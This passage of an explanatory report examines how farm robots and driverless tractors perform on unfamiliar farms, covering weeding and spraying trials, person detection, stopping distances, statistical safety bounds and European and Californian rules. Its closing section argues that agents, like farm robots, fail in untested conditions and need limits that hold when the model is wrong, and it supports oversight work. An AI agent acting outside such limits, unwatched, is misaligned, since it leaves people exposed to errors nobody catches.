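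Self-recovery, such as reversing after a crash and trying again, reduces the number of calls by more than it reduces the labour, because the cases it solves are probably the easy ones. Suppose half the calls take 1 minute and half take 5, for an average of 3. If the robots learn to solve all the 1-minute cases, calls come half as often, every 28.4 minutes, but each takes 5 minutes. One person can then keep 5.7 robots driving instead of 4.7, a gain of about a fifth.

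Each intervention can also become training data, and Ji and colleagues used interventions this way to train their failure predictor. In its advertisement, Carbon Robotics says that lessons from the remote centre go to the engineers so that the tractors need less help over time. This should work well for recurring obstacles, such as irrigation pipes.

But the records leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as the beets that a weeder killed with high confidence. Mistakes by the staff also become wrong labels, so the "No" from Austin would teach a model that the bus had no active signals. And new data arrive too late to help with the surge that produced them, because a model retrained on this year's late-season maize will only be ready for next year's.

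After the power cut, Waymo mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It gave its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes another backlog less likely, but it also removes some of the human checks Waymo had added out of caution. KQED reports that the company also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. At the hearing, Waymo's representative couldn't say how many extra people it had hired.

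## How well do commercial farm robots work from farm to farm?

Makers of farm machines can also reduce the need for human help by controlling the conditions in which their machines work. Some keep the lighting constant or design machines that don't need to recognise the crop, while others need the grower to change how the crop grows.

### Controlling the light

The Wageningen sprayer's cameras sat inside a lit box, which kept sunlight and shadows out of the pictures. *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Grimm and Lee, 2026) describes a similar design for pruning grapevines. The robot straddled the row with a box-like structure that had its own lamps, because strong sunlight disrupts the depth cameras that locate branches. A later vine-pruning robot had no box and instead used a lighting system that controls the exposure of each picture.

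Commercial weeders also carry lamps. The LaserWeeder G2 from Carbon Robotics is about 6 m wide and has high-intensity LEDs and 36 cameras (Loria, 2026, *AI-powered LaserWeeder scans 150 million images to identify weeds*).

Lamps might work better than the colour correction that Gogoll's team tested, because they also weaken shadows. But steady light removes only one source of covariate shift, and a beet with six leaves will still look different from one with two.

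### Weeding by seed position

The FD20, a robot from the Danish company FarmDroid, sows the crop and records the position of each seed. On later passes, it hoes the ground except around those positions. It doesn't have to distinguish crop plants from weeds, so new weed species and unusual soil colours can't make it mistake one for the other. However, it can only weed fields it has sown, and it has to leave a margin around each plant.

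A Finnish team measured the results in *Assessment of the Performance of a Field Weeding Location-Based Robot Using YOLOv8* (2024). In 2023, the robot sowed beets 18 cm apart in a 2-hectare clay field, then weeded it seven times between mid-May and mid-July. The team set the hoe to stop 4 cm before each beet and start again 5 cm after it, so it skipped 9 of every 18 cm, or half of the ground along the row.

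In early July, the robot's part of the field had 4.3 weeds per square metre. The part treated with herbicide had 1.4, and an untreated part had about twice as many as the robot's part. The robot had removed most weeds between the rows but left the most harmful ones, those close to the beets. Over the previous eight days, the number of weeds in its part had hardly changed, but the area they covered had tripled. The beets there had doubled in area, while those in the herbicide part had tripled.

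These counts come from one field in one season. The team couldn't tell whether the robot had worked poorly in the weediest patches or those patches had more weeds to begin with. They also counted most of the weeds with a detector that found 80% of the weeds in their labelled images. The detector's true rate may be lower, because they split overlapping pictures at random between training and testing.

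The same paper summarises an earlier comparison by Gerhards and colleagues, who counted weeds by hand in small parts of several fields. The commercial robots they tested, some of which also worked from plant positions, left 2 to 6 weeds per square metre, while herbicide left 1 to 4. The Finnish result is therefore typical. A camera that located each beet's stem might let the hoe cut closer, but the robot would again depend on recognising beets.

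### Rearranging the greenhouse

Peppers in Dutch greenhouses grow up wires in a V shape, 3 or 4 m high. SWEEPER, a harvesting robot that Wageningen University & Research developed with partners, can't see or reach the fruit on the inside of the V. According to FHI's *Sweeper plukrobot zet zijn tanden in paprikaoogst*, it can harvest about half the fruit. The designers intended it for peppers grown in single rows, with few leaves in front of the fruit and no clusters.

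*Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (Arad, Balendonck and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-week test of the robot on 262 peppers in a commercial greenhouse. The robot harvested 18% of the peppers in the unmodified crop and 61% in the conditions that suited it best, which the team created by modifying part of the crop to resemble the one the robot was designed for.

Light can't explain much of this gap, because SWEEPER has its own. Kleis, writing for the university's magazine, describes rows of LEDs around the camera that give every colour picture the same flash. Reach explains part of the gap but not all of it. Preliminary figures in Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous mobile robot aided by 3D vision harvests sweet peppers* separate out the peppers on the front of the stems:

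| Peppers counted | Ordinary crop | Modified crop |
|---|---|---|
| All ripe peppers | 20% | 49% |
| Only those on the front | 31% | 62% |

Even among peppers on the front, the robot's success rate was half as high in the ordinary crop. Clusters and leaves probably account for much of the difference, since the team expected better results from a crop with fewer of both. The team also expected the Sardinero variety to suit the robot better than Gialte, but its tests didn't confirm this, according to HortiDaily's *Sweeper robot shows promising results*.

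In 2018, the SWEEPER project's partners predicted a commercial robot within four or five years (Wageningen University & Research's *SWEEPER demonstrated its harvesting robot for the first time*). They based this on the 62% harvest rate in the modified crop. For a grower who kept the V-shaped rows, the robot would have left more than four in five peppers on the plant. Switching to single rows means replanting the greenhouse, so the grower has to weigh that cost against the wages the robot would save.

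### Orchards grown as flat walls

Many fruit growers already tie their trees' branches to wires so that each row forms a nearly flat, leaning wall, which makes hand work easier and gives a robot a simpler shape to work on. Jain and colleagues' research robot prunes such trees. A person chooses where to cut, and a learned controller uses a camera on the robot's arm to guide the cutter there. The team trained the controller entirely in simulation, with one version for apple trees and another for cherry trees.

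| Trees | Lean | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, commercial orchard | about 30° | 10 of 14 |
| Cherries, experimental orchard | about 45° | 5 of 14 |
| Apple branches, laboratory | upright | 9 of 10 |

The apple orchard closely matched the simulation, but the cherry trees leaned more steeply than the team had assumed, which put 13 of the 14 targets outside the space where the controller had learned to work. That is a likely reason for the difference in results between the orchards, though with so few attempts, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

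The success rates are also higher than the robot would achieve in everyday pruning, because the team chose branches that were easy to reach. The robot succeeded on 7 of 15 laboratory targets that the team picked for variety.

Better vision wouldn't have prevented most of the 14 failures in the table. In six, the arm's safety system stopped it in an awkward position that the simulated arm could move through smoothly. In another six, the robot ran out of time before it had lined up the cutter, and in two it was about to hit something solid. The developers could retrain the controller for steeper trees, which would be much easier than persuading growers to change the angle of their trees.

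### What a sensitivity setting does

Deere's See & Spray, a sprayer with cameras along its boom, has to work in ordinary fields of corn, cotton and soybean. It uses a different model for each crop, and the operator tells it which crop is in the field, which removes one kind of concept shift. For each pixel, the model estimates the probability that it shows a weed, the crop or neither. Where the weed probability exceeds a threshold, the machine opens every nozzle whose spray can reach that spot.

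The operator sets the spraying threshold by choosing one of five sensitivity settings, from "lowest" to "highest". Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*. In the 2022 software, the highest setting meant a threshold of 0.4, the medium one 0.7 and the lowest 0.9. If the model gives a leaf a 0.6 probability of being a weed, the sprayer treats it at the highest setting and skips it at the other two. A farmer who chooses a higher setting to avoid missing weeds therefore sprays more plants that may not be weeds and saves less herbicide.

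The soybean and cotton varieties in these trials tolerate the herbicides, so spraying a crop plant by mistake does little harm beyond wasting herbicide. The cost rule for acting under uncertainty justifies a threshold of 0.9 only if missing a weed costs barely more than the herbicide to treat it.

The display doesn't show the threshold or the chance of hitting a weed of a given size, and the thresholds can change when Deere updates the software. Avent and colleagues suggest letting the operator enter the size of the weeds instead. The machine could then pick a threshold that gives at least a 90% chance of treating them.

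### Sprayer trials in five states

For that study, the team ran 11 experiments in Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Mississippi and North Carolina in 2022. They put numbered stakes beside 7,971 weeds, added blue dye to the herbicide and checked each weed for dye after the sprayer passed. The dye shows which weeds the sprayer hit but not whether they died.

The setting mattered more than anything else. For a pigweed 2.5 cm tall and wide between soybean rows, the team's statistical model gives these chances of treatment:

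| Sensitivity | Threshold | Chance of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.4 | 91.1% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 73.3% |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 53.2% |

The next factor was weed species. On average, the sprayer treated 98.0% of morning glories but only 85.1% of yellow nutsedge, whose thin, upright leaves show little surface to a downward-facing camera. At these rates, the same machine would miss about 2 weeds in 100 on a farm with mostly morning glories and about 15 in 100 on a farm with mostly nutsedge. The averages include plots that the team sprayed completely, so the sprayer probably misses more weeds in ordinary use.

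Wider weeds were easier to hit, and weeds within the crop row were slightly harder to hit than those between rows. Hit rates didn't differ significantly among the three crops, which suggests that Deere's separate models worked about equally well. Weed density also made no difference, possibly because each nozzle sprays a wide fan, so an undetected weed often got herbicide meant for its neighbour, as in the Wageningen trial.

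Of these trials, this study comes closest to testing a commercial machine from farm to farm, but it doesn't give results by site. The team left location out of the analysis because they wanted one estimate for all the fields. If the sprayer did much worse in North Carolina than in Illinois with the same weeds and settings, the averages wouldn't show it.

Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for the work, and three of the authors worked for Blue River. That is a reason to treat the results with care, although the finding that the lowest setting misses almost half of small pigweeds is unfavorable to the product. Avent and colleagues add that Deere has updated the system since 2022, so the current version may do better.

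### Three years in one field

Missing a weed has consequences that a single season doesn't reveal. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, compared the highest and lowest settings with ordinary spraying on the same soybean plots in Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024. The main weed was Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that has become resistant to many herbicides. The figures are three-year averages:

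| | Whole plot sprayed | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first pass | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Area sprayed, second pass | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |
| Cost of spraying after the crop emerged, per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |

The lowest setting looks best on cost and yield. The extra yield may come from sparing the soybeans, which use energy to break down the herbicide even though they tolerate it. But the number of weeds on those plots at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. The number didn't rise significantly over the three years at the highest setting.

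The weeds multiplied because of the time between the two passes. Palmer amaranth can grow up to 29 cm in a week, and the main herbicide controls it poorly once it is taller than about 8 cm. A seedling that the sprayer missed on the first pass was often too big to kill on the second, 11 to 21 days later. The survivors had set seed by harvest, which changed the field the sprayer would work in the following year.

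A farmer who chose a setting after one season would probably choose the lowest, which saved $22 more per hectare than the highest, but the team considers that setting's effect on weeds unacceptable. The rise from 867 to 11,300 works out to 262% a year, which matches the team's paper. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, a University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture press release issued before the paper, gives the figure as 280%.

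At higher settings, targeted spraying has controlled weeds as well as ordinary spraying elsewhere too. In *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2024) tested the medium setting over two years in Arkansas and Mississippi. It saved 28.4% to 62.4% of the herbicide applied after the weeds emerged, with comparable weed control.

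In Nebraska, Leise and colleagues used the highest one, and See & Spray controlled 92% of waterhemp, another pigweed, compared with 91% for ordinary spraying. Avent and colleagues, who summarise that trial, also report that a rival system from Greeneye Technology controlled at least 90% of Palmer amaranth in corn.

These results are encouraging for large fields of common American crops. They are weaker evidence of how well the robots work on farms with other crops or weeds, or when farmers choose a lower setting to save money.

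Deere's own figures cover far more land than the university trials. John Deere (2025) reports that customers used See & Spray on more than five million acres (about two million hectares) in 2025 and cut their use of non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that have already emerged, by nearly 50% on average. That fits the trial results, but savings alone can't show that a sprayer works well, because one that misses more weeds also saves more herbicide. Deere also earns more when savings are high, because it charges $5 for every acre of crop that the machine doesn't spray.

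### Trials of laser weeders

Laser weeders detect weeds with cameras and burn each one's growing point. Rutgers' *Blast Them* (2025) describes trials that Rutgers and Cornell researchers ran with a Carbon Robotics demonstration machine in spinach, peas and beet in the spring and summer of 2024. The lasers controlled weeds as well as herbicides did.

Carbon Robotics' *Laser Weeding Results* quotes the university researchers' published paper on crop damage. Stunting stayed at or below 1%, and crop biomass rose by more than 30% when lasers replaced herbicides. The finding comes from the universities, though the company chose to quote it. Part of the gain may come from avoiding herbicide injury, since vegetable growers have few herbicides to choose from and some of these harm the crop.

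Lasers depend on timing more than sprayers do. Rutgers (2026), which summarises work since 2024, reports that lasers give excellent control of small broadleaved weeds and work best between the first seed leaves and two true leaves. If rain keeps the machine out of the field for two weeks, its cameras may still recognise every weed, but the weeds may be too big for the lasers to kill. Scott Stoddard, a University of California farm adviser, says in Growing Produce's *Laser Weed Control in the Farm Field* that lasers reduce hand weeding but don't eliminate it, and that they don't work on big weeds.

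Some growers may do best with both herbicide and laser weeding. Growing Produce's *Auto Weeders Becoming Potent New Tools in Vegetable Fields* describes a 2023 spinach trial in which researchers applied a herbicide two days after sowing and used lasers eleven days later. Each treatment alone reduced the number of weeds and the hours of hand weeding, but using both reduced them the most.

All these trials were in vegetables. According to Precision Farming Dealer's *Large Plant Model Allows LaserWeeder Operators to Update Targets*, the economics have slowed adoption in row crops. A Swedish advisory note, EU CAP Network's *Laser weeding*, puts the price at about €1 million and upwards and reports the company's claim that the machine kills some 99% of weeds in the rows. None of these university trials tested the same machine on many farms, so they can't show how much its performance varies from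 farm to farm.

### Updates from customers' fields

Machines on customers' farms can collect a variety of images that a research team could not. In February 2026, Carbon Robotics launched what it calls a Large Plant Model, trained on 150 million labelled plants. The data came from more than 175 machines in over 100 crops and 15 countries, according to Loria. The company claims that a farmer can start weeding any field or crop within minutes, including crops the machine has never worked in.

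Loria writes of 150 million images, but the company writes of 150 million plants, and one image can show dozens of seedlings. The number is also smaller than it sounds, because a single machine running at the advertised top speed of 10,000 weeds a minute would kill 150 million weeds in 250 hours. The fleet therefore encounters far more plants than anyone labels, and the model's accuracy on unusual farms depends on which plants the company chooses to label.

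The Wageningen study of 25 datasets and the BASF herbicide trials suggest that a large and varied collection of training data should help. But the BASF network did worst in the United States, which had supplied none of its plant images. Fleet data are similarly biased towards places where a company already has customers. They include the least from growers with rare crops in new regions, who most need the model to generalize.

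For such cases, Carbon Robotics offers Plant Profiles. The operator picks two or three pictures of a weed or crop on an iPad and uploads them, and the machine's behaviour changes immediately. If the feature works as described, it needs far fewer pictures than the Wageningen detector, which needed at least 25. But an operator who labels a crop seedling as a weed could direct the lasers at the crop. Brett Goodwin, the company's marketing chief, describes the feature in Loria's article but gives no figures for how much it improves accuracy.

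Deere updates its models as well. The Arkansas team used whichever version commercial sprayers had that year, so their three-year results cover several versions. They suggest using their list of often-missed weeds to decide which plants to photograph for the next version. Because of regular updates, farmers may no longer be using the tested model by the time a trial's results come out. A new version could also perform worse on one farm even if it is better on average.

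The company is the only source for the claims about new fields and crops, and for those about money. Goodwin says that most machines are designed to pay for themselves in one to three years and that weeding costs fall by up to 80%. About a quarter of buyers buy a second machine, often within a year. Repeat orders are better evidence than advertising, because those farmers had seen how the first machine performed in their own fields. They don't show how well it worked for the other three quarters, some of whom may have had too little land to need another.

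## How is a heavy driverless machine shown to be safe around people?

Trials can measure the error rates of weeders and sprayers because errors are common. A few thousand weeds were enough to estimate the error rate of Deere's See & Spray well. But people rarely step in front of a driverless tractor, and a single missed detection can kill someone, so nobody can wait for accidents to measure how often the tractor fails to detect people.

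People on farms are also harder to detect than people on streets. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) points out that farm workers crouch, climb ladders and stand half inside trees, while pictures collected for self-driving cars mostly show people standing or walking. Someone who has fallen into tall weeds is hard to see and unable to move away. An orchard tractor can't stop for everything in front of it, because it often has to push through branches.

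### How a driverless tractor decides to stop

Deere described its first autonomous tractor in Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). It worked like this:

1. Six pairs of cameras covered all sides of the tractor and took about three pictures a second.
2. The software compared the two pictures from each pair to estimate how far away things were.
3. A neural network used colour and distance to put every pixel into one of five categories: ground, sky, trees, large objects, or the implement the tractor was pulling.
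4. If something other than ground, sky or the implement came within about 10 m, the tractor stopped.
5. Several people independently checked the pictures. If they all judged it a false alarm, they restarted the tractor, which took about 23 seconds in total. Otherwise, the farmer got a message and decided what to do.

"Large objects" covers vehicles, animals, buildings and rocks, so the network can detect a person without identifying them as human. Someone in unfamiliar clothes only has to look different from the ground to be detected, which should make the system less sensitive to distribution shift than one that searches for human shapes.

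The dangerous errors are those that classify a person as something the tractor ignores. The tractor has to ignore the implement it pulls, such as a plough, or it would never move. But if someone stands against the plough and the network labels the person's pixels as implement, the tractor won't stop. Deere sold the first version with one particular plough, which at least kept the implement's appearance nearly constant.

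Deere trained the network on more than 200 million pairs of images from nearly 20 states. The article doesn't report how many of those pairs showed people or how often the network missed a person. Later versions of the network may work differently.

### Person detection in two orchards

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* reports the first large public test of person detection on farms. Between 2013 and 2015, a Carnegie Mellon team filmed people from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and from a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard, using a mannequin to show falls.

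Their score is the share of people that a detector finds, averaged over several limits on false alarms and several rules for how closely the predicted box must match. The table gives results for their own detector, trained on one or both places:

| Test images | Trained on oranges | Trained on apples | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange grove | 52.0% | 41.9% | 59.1% |
| Apple orchard | 43.4% | 61.1% | 65.8% |
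| Person more than 70% visible | 52.9% | 54.9% | 67.3% |
| Person 30% to 70% visible | 37.4% | 32.4% | 47.2% |
| Person falling, lying down or on a ladder | 13.0% | 37.6% | 41.1% |

In a fair comparison, with both detectors tested on the same images, the one trained in the other orchard scored 17.7 points lower in the apple orchard and 10.1 points lower in the orange grove. The orange-trained detector did worst on people who had fallen or were on ladders. Such images made up only about 6% of its training data, compared with about 17% of the apple-trained detector's. The overall score fell from 59.4% to 57.0% when street scenes were added to the training data.

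These scores exaggerate the danger somewhat, because a tractor takes many pictures of the same person and can stop even if the box fits poorly. But the limits on false alarms were also loose. At 7.5 pictures a second, even the strictest limit allowed one roughly every two minutes. If each false alarm stopped the tractor for 23 seconds, it would lose about 15% of its working time.

Fog, dust or an out-of-focus lens can make person detectors much less reliable. In *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues tested several detectors on pictures with artificial blur and haze, using distance measurements to make the haze thicker around distant objects. They report that changes a person could barely notice sometimes made performance collapse.

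For one detector, the team picked out the pictures that moderate blur or haze had affected most. Making the detector sensitive enough to still find the person in them would have raised the number of false alarms by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Suppose it originally had to accept one false alarm in 10,000 pictures, or one every 22 minutes. A thousandfold increase would mean one every 1.3 seconds, which is too often to run a tractor. These pictures are the worst cases, not the average, but a safety system has to handle them.

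### Detecting anything unusual

Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but leaves still hide people from them. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reviews the safety systems of orchard robots and notes that cameras and laser scanners can both miss partly hidden objects. One autonomous tractor in the review also had blind spots at its sides and rear and below its forward sensors.

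The Grillon, a two-ton weeding rover from the French company Cyclair, has a safety laser 80 cm above the ground so that the crop doesn't trigger it. The laser can't detect anything shorter than that, so it could miss a person lying down or a crouching child.

In *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers*, Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues (2026) added a camera system that needs no examples of obstacles. They trained it on 5,400 pictures of rapeseed fields with nothing in the way. The network learns to reconstruct the features of a normal scene, using the preceding pictures to account for the rover's movement. It reconstructs unfamiliar things badly, so a large error suggests an obstacle.

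The team then tested the system, called VMTAD, in rapeseed and in maize, a crop it had not trained on. Each pair of pictures had one with an obstacle and one without, and the score is the share of pairs the system ranked correctly, as in the tests on unknown moths.

| Method | Rapeseed | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| VMTAD, full version | 0.973 | 0.880 |
| VMTAD, fast version | 0.950 | 0.823 |
| PatchCore | 0.977 | 0.917 |
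| SimpleNet | 0.938 | 0.919 |

The full version ranked 2.7% of such pairs wrongly in rapeseed and 12% in maize. SimpleNet, a method designed for factory inspection, was the weakest of the four in rapeseed but the best in maize. A manufacturer that tested only in rapeseed would have chosen the wrong safety system for maize. Biardeau and colleagues think VMTAD learned too narrow a range of what is normal, because small shadows in the maize sometimes triggered it.

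Most of the obstacles were things like tarpaulins, hoses and fence posts, and people appeared only occasionally, so this still doesn't test whether the rover stops for people. The score also doesn't give a miss rate, which depends on where the manufacturer sets the stopping threshold.

### From missed detections to injuries

Detecting a person helps only if the machine can still stop. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, then:

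stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With the full version of VMTAD, the Grillon takes 0.34 seconds to go from a picture to a braking command. At its top speed of 1.2 m/s, it travels 0.41 m in that time and another 0.22 m while braking, for a total of 0.63 m. That speed and braking distance imply a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s².

A slow machine can be safe with a detector that would be inadequate on a fast one. Suppose leaves hide a crouching person until the rover is 2 m away. At 1.2 m/s, the rover has just over a second to detect the person in time to stop. At 3 m/s with the same brakes, it would need 2.4 m to stop, so it would hit the person at about 1.6 m/s even if it detected them in the first picture that showed them.

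*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calculates how detection errors and human behaviour combine to create risk. The robot drives through strawberry tunnels at night and controls mildew with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. An earlier hazard study found that the risk was highest when the robot was moving from one row to the next and someone approached from the side.

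The model divides the surroundings into a green zone more than 7 m from the robot, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 m and a red zone within 3 m. At each step, a person moves closer with a certain probability, and the detector registers them with a probability that depends on the zone. If it does, the robot pauses. The model counts an injury whenever the person enters the red zone while the robot is changing rows.

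| Detector | Chance of detection, green zone | Chance of detection, yellow zone | Risk compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0% | 0% | same |
| Ordinary | 40% | 70% | about a tenth |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | about a hundredth |

The probability of injury was above 0.1 with no detector and above 0.01 with the ordinary one. That implies a probability of roughly 0.001 with the high-performance detector. At that rate, 1,000 robots that each had ten such encounters a season would cause about ten injuries. Making people more aware of the danger also lowered the risk, but not enough by itself.

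The team meant the model for comparing designs early on, and they chose its probabilities instead of measuring them. The model also treats the detector's accuracy as fixed. If mist in the tunnel made a high-performance detector perform like an ordinary one, the risk would rise about tenfold although nothing on the robot had changed.

Another assumption is that missing a person in one zone doesn't make the detector more likely to miss them in the other. If it detects 99% of people in each zone, it would then miss a person in both only once in 10,000 approaches. But a person in dark clothes behind a tray of plants may be hard to detect from any distance. If the detector always missed the same people in both zones, it would miss a person in both once in 100 approaches.

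The model leaves out speed and braking and uses the 3 m boundary in their place. That is reasonable for a lamp, which can switch off almost instantly, but a similar model of a mower would need a boundary that moved outward as the mower went faster.

### What a clean record proves

A manufacturer may report that its machine has met thousands of people and detected every one. Suppose the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent. The probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

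(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. With no misses in 3,000 encounters, the miss rate is therefore below about 0.1%. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take 3 million encounters, also with no misses. With one miss, the manufacturer would need about 4,700 encounters to support the 0.1% limit.

Encounters are often far from independent. The Carnegie Mellon collection has 76,662 pictures of people, but of only eleven different people. Suppose a detector found a person in every picture. If detection depended entirely on who the person was, this would amount to eleven successes, and the miss rate for other people could be as high as 24%. Detection also depends on pose, clothing and leaves, so the true limit would lie between 24% and the much lower limit that would apply if all the pictures were independent.

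Even 3,000 independent encounters test a detector only under the conditions in which they took place. On a test farm, just six of the 3,000 might involve someone crouching in tall weeds. If the detector misses 5% of such people and nobody else, it has a 74% chance of detecting all six and finishing with a perfect record. On a vegetable farm where workers crouch in a fifth of all encounters, the same detector would miss 1% of people, ten times the limit the test seemed to support.

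In that example, the detector works equally well in both places and only the mix of encounters changes. In practice, its miss rate for each kind of encounter can also change, as it did between the oranges and the apples. A different season brings taller weeds, thicker leaves and heavier clothes.

To support a claim about other farms, a manufacturer has to sample farms as well as encounters. The same formula then applies, with farms as the unit. If the machine met the required standard on all of 30 randomly chosen farms, it would fall short on fewer than about 10% of similar farms. Showing that it met the 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 encounters on each farm, or 90,000 in all. Strictly speaking, a software update that changed the detector would restart the count.

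Nobody can ethically send 90,000 people in front of a tractor, so manufacturers have to test with a combination of dummies, recorded video and supervised driving. Tests with dummies can be repeated many times but vary little. Recorded video is more varied, but it can't show whether the machine would have stopped in time.

### Standards and European law

The main international standard, ISO 18497, was revised in 2024 and covers partly automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machines. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, describe it as a set of design principles, with guidance on testing and on what manufacturers must tell users about remaining risks. The standard also defines a test obstacle meant to represent a seated person.

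Japan and France have developed test procedures that use this obstacle. In the Japanese test for tractors, testers place obstacles in front of and behind the machine, which must give a warning and stop without touching them. The French procedure repeats the obstacle test in artificial fog and rain. It also uses a heated dummy of a child, standing or lying down, in a field or between orchard rows.

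The French tests come closer to the difficult cases, but they cover only a small part of the situations a machine will meet. If a robot stopped for the dummy in 300 runs out of 300, its miss rate for that dummy in those positions would be below about 1%. That rate wouldn't apply to a picker in a brown coat under a vine. Piovaccari and colleagues also note that no internationally recognised certification exists.

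The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will be the European Union's first law to deal explicitly with autonomous mobile machinery. It takes effect on 20 January 2027. Piovaccari and colleagues give the date as 14 January, which was in the regulation's original text before an official correction. As of December 2026, the older Machinery Directive still applies, and neither it nor the separate regulation for tractors addresses autonomous vehicles.

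The new regulation classes machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning as high-risk and requires them to go through official certification. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour", so it could be disputed whether the rule covers a network that learns before sale and never changes afterwards. This distinction matters less for distribution shift than it seems, because a frozen network can also fail in a new field, though at least its test results still apply to it.

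### California's operator rule

California's workplace safety rules, by contrast, have since 1977 required self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) reports that the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, clarified in August 2024 that driverless machines may work where no employees are present.

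Manufacturers have tried to change the rule twice. The state's standards board rejected a petition from their trade association in 2019 and one from Monarch Tractor in June 2022, the second by four votes to three, as FWEDA, an equipment dealers' association, reported. The board then set up an advisory committee, and in 2025 its staff presented four options, which Agri-Pulse describes:

- allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people
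- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing
- approve each machine before sale and require reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rules for now

The board has made no decision. In August 2026, *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) reported that the state still required a person to direct vineyard robots that treat disease with ultraviolet light. The AG Information Network of the West reported, in *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends*, that lawmakers had also finished their 2026 session without settling the matter.

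The best argument for keeping the rule is the lack of evidence. The committee found almost no data on injuries involving autonomous tractors anywhere, mainly because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones. This lack of data can't show whether the tractors are safe, since the 3/n bound requires a count of encounters and a reliable way of noticing misses. A person on the machine can also recognise a fallen worker in conditions the detector's developers didn't anticipate. Labour groups are worried about jobs as well as safety. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reported that two union-affiliated board members criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trials.

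Opponents reply that operators are also at risk. The operator of an orchard sprayer works for hours, often at night, with pesticide drifting around the cab. GUSS, a California company, makes a driverless sprayer that removes people from that job. One supervisor in a pickup truck watches up to eight machines. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau argues that regulators should compare autonomous machines with today's tractors, not with an unattainable ideal. That comparison is right because tractors with drivers also run people over. But it requires injury rates for both kinds of machine, and so far they exist only for ordinary tractors.

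The rule also makes that evidence harder to collect. According to Agri-Pulse, Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers told the committee that the industry needs data to update the law but must collect it under the existing law. Companies can apply for permission to run experiments, though by late 2025 only Monarch had gone through the process. Data from other states would help, but Florida's orange groves and Pennsylvania's apple orchards were different enough to lower a detector's score.

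The exemption for empty fields doesn't entirely avoid the detection problem either. Farms rarely have secure fences, and Pezzementi and colleagues note that workers don't always stay clear of automated tractors. Someone has to make sure the field is empty, or the machine has to detect anyone in it.

Some protections don't depend on recognising people. The GUSS sprayer moves at about 2 miles an hour (0.9 m/s), and its bumpers shut off the engine and lock the brakes on contact. Its supervisors wear a vest that signals the machine to pause when they come within 30 feet (about 9 m). Leaves and unusual poses can make a camera miss a person, but they shouldn't stop the vest from working. However, the vest protects only those who wear it, so it wouldn't protect a trespasser or a visiting child.

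The staff's option of limiting weight and speed near people has the same advantage, because it reduces the stopping distance and the harm from a collision even when the detector misses someone. But it would exclude the large tractors that farmers most want to automate. For those, John Shutske, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other experts recommend several layers of protection, including electronic boundaries, warnings to workers and automatic recording of near misses. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so recording them would reveal a weakness sooner, as long as the recorder doesn't rely on the same detector that missed the person.

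## What does this imply for AI agents in uncontrolled settings?

A driverless tractor can do only a few things, and its maker still can't easily show that it will do them safely on the next farm. An AI agent can do far more. It is a large AI model that works through a task in many steps, by running commands, writing software or using websites, often for hours without a person watching. The argument that the farm results carry over to agents has four premises:

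1. Farm robots and agents both act in conditions that their training did not cover.
2. Test scores overstate how reliable they are in those conditions.
3. Their warning signals, such as low confidence, fail in the same conditions.
4. People can't deal with every exception.

If all four premises hold, an agent, like a farm robot, needs limits that work even when its model is wrong. But most of the farm evidence comes from networks that classify plants. A network that mistakes thistles for beets may have little in common with an agent that breaks a rule, so each premise needs evidence from agents.

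### Robots that follow instructions

General-purpose robot policies are closer to agents than a weeding robot is. They take camera images and an instruction, such as to put a can of soup in a basket, and output the movements of a robot arm. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 such policies on eight simulated tabletop tasks. It made 22 kinds of change before a task began, such as moving the camera, and 20 during it, such as moving the target object.

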